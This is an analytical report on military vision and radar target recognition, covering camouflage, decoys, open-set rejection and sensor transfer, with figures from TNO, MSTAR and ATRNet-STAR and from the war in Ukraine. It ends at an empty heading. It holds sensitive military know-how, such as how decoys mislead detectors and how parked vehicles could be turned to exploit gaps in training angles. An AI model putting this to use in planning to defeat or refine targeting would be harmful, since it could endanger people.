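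Both editing models made the detector worse on multi-spectral covers than it had been with no artificial camouflage, probably because such covers are rare in the pictures the models learned from. The team then took real photographs of vehicles under multi-spectral covers, had Qwen remove the covers, and fine-tuned it to put them back. Fine-tuning on only 14 such image pairs raised the detector's multi-spectral score from 70.9 to 76.5, about the same as with no artificial camouflage. Raising the artificial share to half brought the score to 79.8 but lowered the overall camouflaged score to 64.9.

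Training on artificial camouflage did not noticeably harm performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. It might still have caused false alarms, which the TNO test could not reveal because every camouflaged photograph in it contained a vehicle. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI*, Alexander Schwegmann of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute warns that camouflage that is too uniform makes classification easier. Printed nets repeat their pattern, and a model could learn to recognise the net. Saab sells camouflage and has an interest in the warning, but it is plausible. If it is right, a net over empty ground could also set off the detector.

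### What camouflaged-object benchmarks leave out

Other researchers train models to outline camouflaged objects pixel by pixel, usually without classifying them. The datasets are small by the standards of computer vision, and *RealCamo* (2025) argues that this has held the field back. In the usual setup, described in *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026), researchers train on 3,040 images from the COD10K dataset and 1,000 from CAMO, then test on the remaining images and on two other datasets of 76 and 4,121 images. Most of the objects are animals. Because the objects are camouflaged from the start, the scores don't show how much camouflage reduces accuracy.

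*Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) points out that researchers also usually train and evaluate these models on the assumption that every image contains a camouflaged object. Given an empty field, such a model may outline a bush. The standard training set leaves out COD10K's 3,000 pictures of plain background and 1,934 of uncamouflaged objects. A new benchmark, OPC16K, combines about 9,000 images of camouflaged objects with 7,000 that contain none. When a drone searches kilometres of countryside, most of its images show no vehicle, so false alarms could matter more than how precisely the model outlines each hidden object.

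Van der Burg and colleagues note that movement usually gives camouflaged objects away, to both people and machines. Most of these benchmarks nevertheless consist of still pictures, although *CAMotion* (2026) includes moving animals of many species. Sayem's results for motion blur suggest that the drone's own movement has the opposite effect, because a shaking camera can make a camouflaged object even harder to see. Tests on sharp pictures would not show this.

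### Small vehicles seen from the air

In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case than the TNO photographs. They flew a drone over woodland, grassland, bare ground and urban areas and photographed camouflaged tanks, missile vehicles and jeeps, some made of metal and some of plastic. Targets filled an average of 0.014% to 0.031% of the image, depending on their type.

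The drone carried a thermal camera, a spectral camera that splits red and near-infrared light into 25 bands, and a polarisation camera, which records the direction in which light waves vibrate. Smooth manufactured surfaces tend to polarise light differently from leaves and soil. Paint that matches the colour of grass may still differ from it in images from at least one of these cameras.

When each camera had its own detector, recall was 52% for thermal images, 59% for spectral and 62% for polarisation. The thermal detector failed on a metal tank, for example. Bare metal gives off little infrared radiation and reflects that of its surroundings, which can make it blend in. The spectral detector reported plastic vehicles in woodland and mixed vegetation where there were none.

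Wang and colleagues then combined the cameras' reports. If two cameras produced overlapping boxes with the same class, the system accepted the object. If only one camera reported an object, the system accepted it only when the confidence was above 0.75. This raised recall to 70%, with 90% precision and an mAP of 82.7 at 50% overlap. DEYOLO, a rival method that merges the images inside the network, had 97% precision but found only 49% of the vehicles.

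This trial can't show how much of the difficulty came from camouflage, because it included no uncamouflaged vehicles. A plain jeep of the same size might also be hard to find. The detectors were also trained on the same types of vehicle, under real camouflage, in the same kinds of scenery, so recall would probably be lower against unfamiliar camouflage in new terrain.

Field trials that compare the same positions with and without camouflage would isolate the effect of camouflage, but they are rare. Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, note that most research on newer camouflage takes place in laboratories or simulations. In their own trial, on a Czech training range, 23 military students used binoculars, thermal sights and a drone to look for mortars and a vehicle hidden under nets and grass at distances of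 150 to 400 metres. The distances and cover were realistic, but the trial tested people, not recognition models.

### Does the training help against unfamiliar camouflage?

Training on artificial camouflage might help only against the kinds included in the training data. If so, an adversary could defeat it by switching to another kind, and the TNO gains would overstate the protection. Schwegmann's general view of these systems, that "AI is strongest on what it has seen often", is consistent with this.

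The multi-spectral results support the objection and suggest that it is too mild. Stein and colleagues did simulate these covers, but the detector still got worse because the simulation was poor. Good simulation helped, but it required photographs of the real covers. An army that hides a new cover until it is needed would deny its opponent those photographs.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the detector trained with black bars. It gained 4.5 points on foliage and 8.1 on netting, although all three kinds of camouflage were new to it. It had apparently learned to rely less on seeing the whole vehicle, which is useful whatever is hiding part of it. On multi-spectral covers, which hide less of the shape, it lost 4.2 points. Training with a larger share of bars turned this loss into a gain of 1.9, but results varied too much across the three training runs for that gain to be meaningful.

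Sayem's experiment offers some further evidence that training can carry over to harsher conditions. Sayem trained a small network on pictures with added blur, noise, fog and other faults at four levels of severity, then tested it at those levels and a fifth, more severe one. Under the worst motion blur, its Dice score fell from 0.685 to 0.562, while SINet-v2, without this training, fell from 0.734 to 0.439. The two networks also differ in design, so training may not explain the whole difference. The small network had also met every type of fault in training, and more severe blur is a smaller change from the training pictures than a new kind of cover would be.

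Greater variety in training seems the natural answer. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on detectors trained with artificial images and found that variety often helped more than realism. This conflicts less with the TNO results than it appears to, because most of the reviewed studies used artificial images to prepare a detector for the real world in general, where appearances vary. Stein and colleagues knew which covers would be in the test, so imitating those covers well was more useful. Variety is probably more useful against an adversary whose next cover is unknown. But Hofmeijer and colleagues also warn that more varied training data does not guarantee that a detector has been trained for what it will encounter, because developers cannot anticipate every variation.

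The objection therefore probably holds for most but not all of the gain. Training on images with bars, which resemble neither foliage nor nets, accounted for 4 to 8 points on those two covers. The other 6 to 16 points came only with training images that looked like the covers in the test. A direct check would be to train on artificial foliage and nets, test on a third cover that also hides the vehicle's shape, and repeat with each cover left out in turn. Stein and colleagues included all their kinds of camouflage in the same training set, so their 69.9 mAP measures performance on familiar camouflage.

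## How do decoys mislead recognition models?

A decoy causes false alarms by presenting the features that a recognition model relies on where there is no real target, whereas camouflage removes those features and mostly causes misses. Russia and Ukraine both use decoys heavily, and some have drawn fire. But few public experiments measure how often a recognition model mistakes a decoy for the real thing, and none of the reports from Ukraine includes a rate. In the closest experiment, on landmines, a detector did slightly better on plastic copies than on real mines.

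### What a decoy has to copy

A detector reports a tank when an object's features resemble those of the tanks in its training images. A decoy therefore has to copy only the features that the sensor records and the model uses. From directly above, a painting of an aircraft can have much the same outline as a real one. According to Online.UA's *russians are increasing the number of decoy aircraft at airfields*, Russian forces have painted such silhouettes at almost all the airfields that Ukrainian drones can attack. Paint has no height or engine heat, so it should work less well from a low angle or against a thermal camera. Even on ordinary satellite images, a human analyst could identify the paintings.

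Decoys need different materials to fool radar and heat sensors. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, describes Inflatech's inflatable copy of the M270 rocket launcher, which uses synthetic silk fabric and built-in heaters to imitate the real launcher's radar echo and heat. A Luneburg lens can make a small foam drone return the radar echo of a larger aircraft. The lens is a layered ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector, which sends them back towards the radar.

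A radar detector may respond to a target-like echo regardless of what produced it. *Physics-Based Synthetic Training for Automatic Target Detection in Radar Imaging* trained a detector on simulated echoes and tested it on measurements from three real radars. The detector could pick up a target-like response without identifying a distinct physical object.

War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that a decoy must imitate whichever signature the enemy is searching for. Radio decoys transmit signals like those of a real unit. Enemy electronic-warfare units can easily find the radios of squads and platoons, so a few extra transmitters could make it much harder to tell where the soldiers are.

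Some decoys cause misses as well as false alarms. An aircraft under attack can release flares that resemble its own radiation, shape and motion. *Infrared Aircraft Detection Algorithm Based on High-Resolution Feature-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Network* notes that these flares may also cover part or all of the aircraft in the image. Other decoys change an object's apparent class. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has put mock-up air-to-air missiles on real attack drones. A model could correctly detect such a drone but misclassify it as carrying air-to-air missiles.

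### Twenty vehicles and sixty decoys

Suppose an area holds 20 real vehicles and 60 decoys. A model with a recall of 0.9 reports 18 of the vehicles. If it also accepts half of the decoys as real, it makes 30 false reports. Only 18 of its 48 reports are then correct, a precision of 0.375. In general, leaving out false alarms from the background,

precision = rR / (rR + aD)

where R is the number of real vehicles, D the number of decoys, r the recall, and a the share of decoys that the model accepts. The table keeps the 20 vehicles and the recall of 0.9, and compares this model with one that accepts only 5% of decoys.

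| Decoys present | Precision, accepting 50% of decoys | Precision, accepting 5% of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 38% | 86% |
| 200 | 15% | 64% |

The first row shows a test set without decoys, on which the two models score the same. A larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish them either, because the share of decoys a model accepts (a) affects precision only when the number of decoys (D) is above zero. To reach 90% precision against 60 decoys, a model with this recall could accept only two of them, or about 3%. Developers can't estimate the share a model accepts without testing it on decoys.

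Decoys protect real vehicles when the attacker's ammunition is limited, even though recall is 90% in every row. Suppose the attacker has 18 munitions and fires each at a different report. Without decoys, all 18 are fired at real vehicles. With 60 decoys and the first model, about 7 are, if the attacker has no other way to choose among the reports.

If decoys are perfect copies, the model reports them as often as it reports real vehicles. Precision is then the share of objects that are real, here 20 in 80, or 25%. This is the worst case for the attacker unless the model reports decoys more often than real vehicles.

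### What decoys have deceived in Ukraine

The largest use of decoys in the war is in the air. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two unarmed Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which makes them look enough like an armed Shahed on radar that defenders treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms, although the headline of a Ukrainian news report linked in the article puts the share at about 40%. If a radar could not tell decoys from armed drones at all, 50 to 60% of the drones it reported as armed would be armed.

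Maurin does not say whether software or a person classified these drones, so they are evidence of deception by radar signature but not of errors by a recognition model. Firing at one is also not always a mistake, because a defender who thinks a drone has a 50% chance of being armed might sensibly shoot at it, especially if the interceptor is cheap. Maurin prices Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone at $2,500 and a Western missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At a 50% chance, and assuming the interceptor always hits, a Sting is worth its price if an armed drone would do more than $5,000 of damage. For a $1 million missile, the damage would have to exceed $2 million. Cheap interceptors therefore reduce the harm from false alarms without improving recognition.

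Most battlefield reports describe decoys misleading people rather than recognition models. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found at a Russian position. According to the brigade, Russian troops leave such dummies in view near real weapons that are much better hidden. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the source, and the first weapon they find may be the dummy. In another case, Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby. The report gives no figures for how often this succeeds.

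Ukraine also uses decoys. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that a Russian Lancet, a drone that circles before diving on its target, struck a wooden Leopard 2A4 under a camouflage net. It is unclear from the account whether an operator or software chose the target. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes footage of Russian tanks firing on mannequins in a trench south of Kharkiv early in the war.

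Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*, by contrast, says that drone operators can tell real tanks from fakes fairly easily. Both accounts can be true. Euromaidan Press notes that a crude copy of an armoured vehicle, canvas over a wooden frame, would probably not fool anyone close by but could still mislead a distant reconnaissance drone.

The number of strikes on decoys is also a poor measure of how often decoys deceive. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), a report in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета on a drone unit near the Dnipro, says that the unit's crews knowingly attack Ukrainian decoys. New operators practise on them, and a crew that has found no better target may hit one when its drone's battery is nearly empty. A video of such a strike would look as if the decoy had fooled the crew.

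Reports of decoys meant for recognition models are newer and less detailed. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) that Russian troops were building false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones equipped with machine vision. Miller (2026) describes the same tactic in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* and says that an AI system could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but neither report gives an example of this happening.

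Maurin proposes aiming deception at the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers, but says that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and would benefit if armies believed that decoys worked on software.

### Experiments on copies and unfamiliar objects

The mine experiment comes closest to measuring the share of decoys that a detector accepts as real. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Thomas Pingel and colleagues at Binghamton University trained a YOLO detector on images of the PFM-1, the small "butterfly" mine, then tested it on an inert PFM-1 and on 3D-printed replicas with matching paint. Precision, recall and mAP were all between 75% and 80% for the replicas, and between 60% and 70%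 for the inert mine.

The team used the replicas as stand-ins for real mines and counted their detection as a success. If the replicas are treated as decoys instead, detecting them is an error. At the middle of each range, the detector would find 13 of 20 real mines and mistake about 46 of 60 replicas for real ones. Only 22% of its reports would be correct, less than the 25% it would get by detecting both at the same rate.

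The researchers suggest that the difference may come from imperfect paint matching, or from a Cyrillic letter cut into inert mines to mark them as training devices. Either would be a shortcut of the kind described earlier, and other replicas might give the opposite result. Rock-Torcivia also reports much lower recall on images from a separate collection, 24% for one version of the detector and 14% for another, but doesn't explain how these figures fit with the higher scores. The comparison between replicas and real mines is therefore more useful than either score alone. However, the comparison covers only one small plastic object, which is far easier to copy than a tank with a hot engine.

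Other experiments leave out the decoys or the recognition model. In *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a tracker to stay on an aircraft that releases flares. They tested it on real footage without flares and on simulated footage, so its performance against real flares remained unknown. Robitaille cites US military studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and concealment greatly reduced attacks on correct targets, particularly when defenders also used decoys. Those studies predate modern recognition models. Robitaille also writes that AI is getting better at distinguishing real equipment from decoys, but gives no error rates.

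Radar researchers have studied the related problem of rejecting vehicles that were not in a model's training data. The 2023 study *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* used a classifier for seven of the vehicles in MSTAR, the radar benchmark described earlier, and measured how well it ranked unfamiliar objects as less familiar than known ones. With more training examples, the classifier became much better at picking out vehicles held out of training, but its scores on other unfamiliar objects hardly changed. The held-out vehicles are the better guide to decoys because they look more like the known classes. However, they were not built to resemble those classes, so they are probably easier to reject than a good decoy.

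### Ways to tell a decoy from a real target

Sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors, forces the adversary to copy several signatures. A thermal camera may show that a wooden tank has no warm engine, and a radar may show that it contains too little metal. The benefit depends on whether the same decoys fool both sensors. Suppose there are 20 real vehicles and 60 decoys, each sensor detects 90% of the vehicles and accepts half of the decoys, and the system reports an object only when both sensors detect it. If the sensors' errors are independent, the system reports about 16 vehicles and 15 decoys, which raises precision from 38% with one sensor to 52%. If every decoy that fools one sensor also fools the other, the system still reports about 16 vehicles but accepts 30 decoys. Precision then falls to 35%, slightly lower than with one sensor, because the second sensor removes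 some real vehicles but no decoys.

Inflatech's heated launcher is an attempt to make a decoy that works in several bands. Sensor fusion still has some value against such decoys, because they cost more and the adversary can afford fewer of them. The rule for combining sensors also matters. The drone system that Wang and colleagues tested on camouflaged vehicles could accept an object based on a confident detection from one camera, so a decoy would only need to fool that camera.

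Activity over time is harder to fake than appearance in a single image. The Russian drone crews in Российская газета's report look for worn paths, a generator's heat, the glint of a tablet screen at night and drones taking off. They attack when they find several of these signs in the same place. Most detectors process one frame at a time, so they would not detect that a decoy launcher had stood untouched for a week.

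Radar can also use motion. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes how spinning propeller blades add a pattern of small frequency shifts to an echo, which can separate drones from birds. The method needs a high sampling rate and works only at limited range. It would also be of little use against a decoy drone with a propeller much like that of the armed drone it imitated. False echoes from a jammer may be easier to expose this way. In simulations, *Intelligent Recognition of Chirp Radar Deceptive Jamming Based on Multi-Pulse Information Fusion* found that a network combining several pulses could recognise every type of false echo tested. Robitaille reports that companies such as GaardTech already sell robotic ground decoys that copy the movements of real vehicles.

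Context can expose a decoy in the wrong place. Robitaille notes that during the 1999 Kosovo war, the Serbian army set up some inflatable bridges where there were no roads. But a recognition model that relies on the background, as Shaya's networks did, might accept a crude copy because it stands where the real vehicle usually does. An analyst who asks whether a bridge leads anywhere is using context to check what the object is for. A model does not learn to do this simply by seeing many bridges beside roads.

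The remaining approach, open-set recognition, lets the model label an object "unknown". An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of one among the classes it knows, so one that knows only vehicles must label a haystack as some type of vehicle. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines open-set recognition as the task of correctly labeling objects from known classes and putting everything else in an extra "unknown" class.

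The simplest method rejects any object whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that this fails when an unknown object gets a high score, as some deliberately misleading images do. A stronger method compares an object's features in the network's next-to-last layer with those typical of each known class. It uses the most unusual training examples to estimate how much real members of a class are likely to differ from what is typical, and rejects objects that differ more. The survey reports that this method rejected many misleading images as well as unknown ones.

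Real radar images are expensive to collect, so Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, combine many models trained on simulated images. They have the models reject targets absent from the training set, because nobody can know in advance which objects will appear in the field.

Open-set recognition should work well against haystacks, unfamiliar civilian trucks and bad copies. Good decoys are harder to reject because their makers try to match the features of the real vehicle. Developers who have captured some decoys can instead train the model to recognise them as a separate class. Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples to label known fakes, so a new decoy would fool it only briefly.

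Any of these filters can also discard real targets. Suppose, in the example with 60 decoys, a filter removes 80% of the decoys the model had accepted and 20% of the vehicles it had found. Precision rises from 38% to 71%, but recall falls from 90% to 72%. An adversary could increase this loss by arming something the filter treats as a decoy. Russia appears to have done this with the Gerbera. Mukhina (2026), in *HUR*, cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying an enlarged version, the Gerbera-2, can fly up to 1,200 kilometres with a warhead of up to 25 kilograms. One with a warhead has already turned up on Poland's coast. A model that had learned to classify every Gerbera as a decoy might miss an armed one.

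## What happens when the sensor differs from the one used in training?

How much accuracy a recognition model loses depends mainly on what the new sensor changes. On a radar benchmark of 40 vehicle types, one model lost about 8 percentage points when the wavelength was shorter and 53 when the viewing angles were steeper. In another experiment, a detector trained on images from one radar satellite found only 17% of the aircraft in images from a second. Unlabelled images from the new sensor, or a handful of labelled ones, can recover about half of such a loss or more.

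### What a new sensor changes

A sensor's wavelength determines which property of a scene it records. A visible-light camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, and a radar records the echoes of its own radio pulses. Radars with different wavelengths can also record the same surface differently. A gravel road is fairly smooth to a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength but rough to one with an 8-millimetre wavelength, so the second radar receives a stronger echo.

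Resolution sets how much detail the image holds. A tank 7 metres long spans about 70 resolution cells at 10-centimetre resolution, but only two or three at 3-metre resolution. Noise hides the fainter parts of a vehicle, and the noise pattern differs between sensors. A new sensor often also flies on a different aircraft or satellite, which changes the height and angle of view.

Software then alters the image. *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, by Kreucher, reports that radar brightness values typically span four or five orders of magnitude, far more than those in photographs. If developers only scale them to between 0 and 1, a few very bright pixels dominate the training. In tests of more than 30 networks, Kreucher usually got better results by keeping the 400 brightest pixels and reducing them to six brightness levels. A model trained on one version of an image may therefore fail on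 another, even if the radar is the same. Compression can do similar harm, because it discards fine detail to save bandwidth and can add blocky edges that the training images lacked.

### How radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed image from many pulses, which a moving aircraft or satellite sends out along its path. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object. As the antenna moves past, the echo's frequency shifts slightly, by an amount that depends on the object's position along the flight path. A computer combines the pulses as if one very long antenna had received them all. In simplified form, the smallest separations that the radar can resolve are

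resolution in distance = c / 2B

resolution along the flight path = λ / 2Δθ

Here c is the speed of light, B the range of frequencies in each pulse, λ the wavelength, and Δθ the angle in radians through which the radar's line of sight turns while it collects the pulses. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew a drone radar whose pulses spanned 1.2 gigahertz, which gives a resolution in distance of 12.5 centimetres. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the line of sight must turn by about 6 degrees to resolve 15 centimetres along the flight path.

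Two photographs of a tank taken from angles two degrees apart look almost identical, but two radar images taken the same way may look different. Smooth metal reflects radio waves like a mirror, so a flat plate can look bright at one angle and nearly disappear at another. Echoes from different parts of the vehicle also interfere. Suppose two metal edges lie 30 centimetres apart, side by side as seen from the radar, and fall in the same resolution cell. Turning the vehicle by a small angle δ, in radians, changes the difference between their round-trip distances by about 2 × 30 cm × δ. When that change reaches half a wavelength, echoes that reinforced each other cancel out. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, this takes a turn of only 1.5 degrees.

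A steeper view also shortens the vehicle's radar shadow. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9 metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees but only 2.5 metres long at 45 degrees. Zhou, Liu and colleagues explain in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) that such changes make images of one vehicle type differ more from each other and can make different types look more alike.

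### MSTAR and its near-perfect scores

In the 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the MSTAR vehicle dataset. Its public part includes two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer, seen from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, according to Liu and colleagues.

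Researchers test networks on MSTAR under either standard or extended operating conditions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes standard conditions as tests on the same individual vehicles as in training, in the same configuration, from somewhat different angles. Extended conditions involve larger changes, such as a much steeper view, a turned turret or another variant of the vehicle. In the usual standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Networks score about 99% on this test.

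The standard test is much easier than its separate training and test images suggest. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) points out that the vehicles stood in the same places for both sets, and that the radar viewed them from nearly the same horizontal directions. A network could therefore identify a T-72 by the bush beside it instead of by the tank itself.

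Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with warning in 2004 and 2005 that several methods owed their high MSTAR scores to identical backgrounds. Belloni and colleagues later found that a classifier relied on both the vehicle and the ground around it. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the ground from the images, and to 27% when they removed the vehicle instead.

A network that Shaya trained only on the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 98.5%, nearly the same as with full images. Since a network could also identify most of the vehicles from the background alone, as described earlier, a score of 99% does not show whether a network relies on the vehicle or the background.

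Even vehicles of the same type may have different radar signatures. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux trained a network on one T-72 and tested it on others with different equipment. Accuracy fell from 93% to 72% on T-72 images and from 80% to 68% on images of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. The radar and the field were the same, so an army that tested only on the vehicles used in training would have overestimated the network's accuracy even without changing the sensor.

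### What newer benchmarks measure

ATRNet-STAR, the newer set of civilian vehicles mentioned earlier, comes from China's National University of Defense Technology and changes the conditions one at a time. It covers vehicles from small cars to heavy trucks in five kinds of scene. The drone viewed them at four depression angles and in two radar bands, X and the shorter-wavelength Ku, and recorded four polarisations, the combinations of directions in which the transmitted and received waves vibrate. The dataset has 194,324 images, although Shaya notes that this counts each view twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

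The table compares ConvNeXt, HiViT and SARATR-X. ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X has the same design as HiViT but was also pretrained on about 180,000 radar images.

| Change between training and test | Training images | ConvNeXt | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| X band to Ku band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
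| One polarisation to the other three | 24,361 | 83.1% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle of 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| One-sixth of horizontal directions to the rest | 18,636 | 21.1% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.5% |

The smaller training sets explain some of the drop from the first row to the others. They don't explain why ConvNeXt scored 40 points higher on polarisation than on depression angle, because those two tests used the same number of training images.

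The effect of horizontal direction was especially uneven. A ConvNeXt model trained on directions from 0 to 60 degrees scored 36.6% on the neighbouring sector, from 300 to 360 degrees, but only 10.6% on the one after that. Satellite orbits are predictable, so an opponent who knew which directions were missing from the training data could turn parked vehicles so that satellites image them from those directions.

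Shaya measured the effect of depression angle with the number of training images held constant. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, while one trained at both 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because half of its images came from a less useful angle. With only 230 images per vehicle type, training at the angle closest to the one expected in use worked better than training at a variety of angles, though a larger collection might change that.

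An army can image its own tanks from every side at a test range, but it probably has far fewer images of an opponent's newest vehicle. Shaya's experiment with missing vehicle types, described earlier for a gap of 45 degrees, resembles this situation. At a gap of 30 degrees, accuracy on the missing types was 28.7%, compared with 41.0% when every type was missing at the test angle. At a gap of 15 degrees, the difference was only 2.4 points. Filling the largest gaps for the opponent's vehicles may therefore matter more than adding images of vehicles the library already covers.

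Liu and colleagues did not test a change of platform. Their published images all come from a drone, though they collected a few satellite images of the same vehicles for a future version. The two bands also shared vehicles, scenes and flights, so the loss of about 8 points between them probably understates the loss from switching to an entirely different radar.

A detector trained on images from one satellite can miss most of the aircraft in images from another. In *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment*, Qin, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN detector on aircraft in 3-metre-resolution images from the TerraSAR satellite and tested it on images from Gaofen-3, which has a resolution of 1 metre and a longer wavelength. Although the test images were finer, the detector found 17% of the aircraft, and only 28%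 of its detections were correct. When the satellites were swapped, it found 33%.

Resolution may account for much of this. Qin and colleagues also trained a detector on vehicles in 10-centimetre images from an airborne radar and tested it on 50-centimetre images in the same band. It found 34% of the vehicles. But matching the resolution is not enough. *SED-FOD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on images from one airborne radar, FARAD-X, and tested it on images from another, MiniSAR. Both have a resolution of 10 centimetres, yet the detector scored 22.5 mAP at 50% overlap. The radars used different bands, and one imaged a dense university campus while the other had imaged a suburban air base ten years earlier.

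### Training on simulated radar images

Simulation can fill gaps in a library before anyone has flown the new sensor or captured the vehicle. A simulator takes a 3D model of a vehicle, calculates how radio waves bounce off it, and adds the resolution and noise of the chosen radar. Whether the result helps depends on how closely the simulated vehicles and ground match the real ones.

Early results from training on simulated images were less impressive than they looked. SAMPLE, a dataset from the Air Force Research Laboratory, pairs measured images of ten vehicles with simulated ones. Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on the simulated images and reached 91% accuracy on the measured ones. But the laboratory had modelled the actual vehicles, down to their equipment, and aligned each pair of images, which nobody could do for an unidentified vehicle in the field.

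Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux tried the same methods with 3D models from the internet, which had some wrong dimensions, misplaced fuel barrels and turrets pointing the wrong way. The method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20% on MSTAR. Training had appeared to go well, so without measured images to test on, the developers would have had no warning. The best of the other methods reached 54% after the team randomly shifted the vehicles in the training images.

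The team then stopped trying to guess the exact conditions and aimed to make the simulated images so varied that the real ones would fall somewhere among them. For every image, they randomly varied the resolution, noise, background and vehicle position, and removed some of the brightest points. They also added small changes calculated to make the network err. Accuracy rose to 75%.

Better physics simulation improved results further. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators using the same 3D models. MOCEM identifies simple shapes that give strong echoes, such as plates and corners, while Salsa traces bouncing rays. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6%, those trained on Salsa images 86.4%, and those trained on both 87.9%. The remaining errors included about a fifth of the T-72 images, which were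 labelled as T-62s, a similar tank.

The ground under the vehicle also matters, because radar waves bounce between the two. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that SAMPLE's simulated images have a uniform random surface that differs visibly from the measured background. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) tested how the simulated ground affects recognition. Training on images simulated without the bounces gave 77.9% accuracy on MSTAR, a perfectly flat ground gave 79.4%, and rough surfaces gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. Since nobody knows in advance where an enemy vehicle will stand, the team also trained on all nine rough surfaces together and reached 86.5%, as good as the best single surface.

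An accuracy of 88% is still well below the 99% of networks trained on MSTAR itself, but the comparison favours those networks because their training images show the same vehicles in the same places as the test images. On the T-72 variants, the simulation-trained networks of 2022 scored 77%, while the network trained on one real T-72 scored 72% on other T-72s. Camus and colleagues used an older network and fewer training techniques for the measured data, so the 5-point difference doesn't prove that simulation is better, though it suggests that most of simulation's apparent disadvantage could disappear on unfamiliar vehicles.

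The team has also worked on MSTAR for years and may have come to favour choices that suit it. Camus and colleagues report similar results with another radar and other vehicles, but give no figures. In their trial, the people training the networks had never seen the test data. All of these tests begin with an image of a single vehicle, so they don't measure how well a system finds one in a landscape.

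### From visible light to infrared

Visible and thermal cameras project a scene in much the same way, so a tank keeps its outline when the camera changes, but its brightness pattern is different. Painted markings and sunlit edges may vanish in a thermal image, while the engine, exhaust and recently driven tracks stand out. A parked tank that has cooled below the temperature of the soil appears darker than the soil, then brighter after its engine has run for a while. Visible-light photographs contain no examples from which a model could learn that these patterns belong to the same tank.

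The drone trial by Wang and colleagues, described in the section on camouflage, does not measure this kind of transfer, because each camera's detector was trained on images from that camera. To measure how much performance drops when the sensor changes, researchers would have to train one detector on photographs and another on thermal images of the same vehicles, then test both on thermal images of those vehicles.

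Features learned from photographs may still be a good starting point for retraining. ConvNeXt, pretrained on photographs, reached 96% on ATRNet-STAR after further training on radar images, which resemble photographs much less than thermal images do. Retraining for a thermal camera should therefore be feasible, but it requires labelled thermal images.

### How much do the remedies recover?

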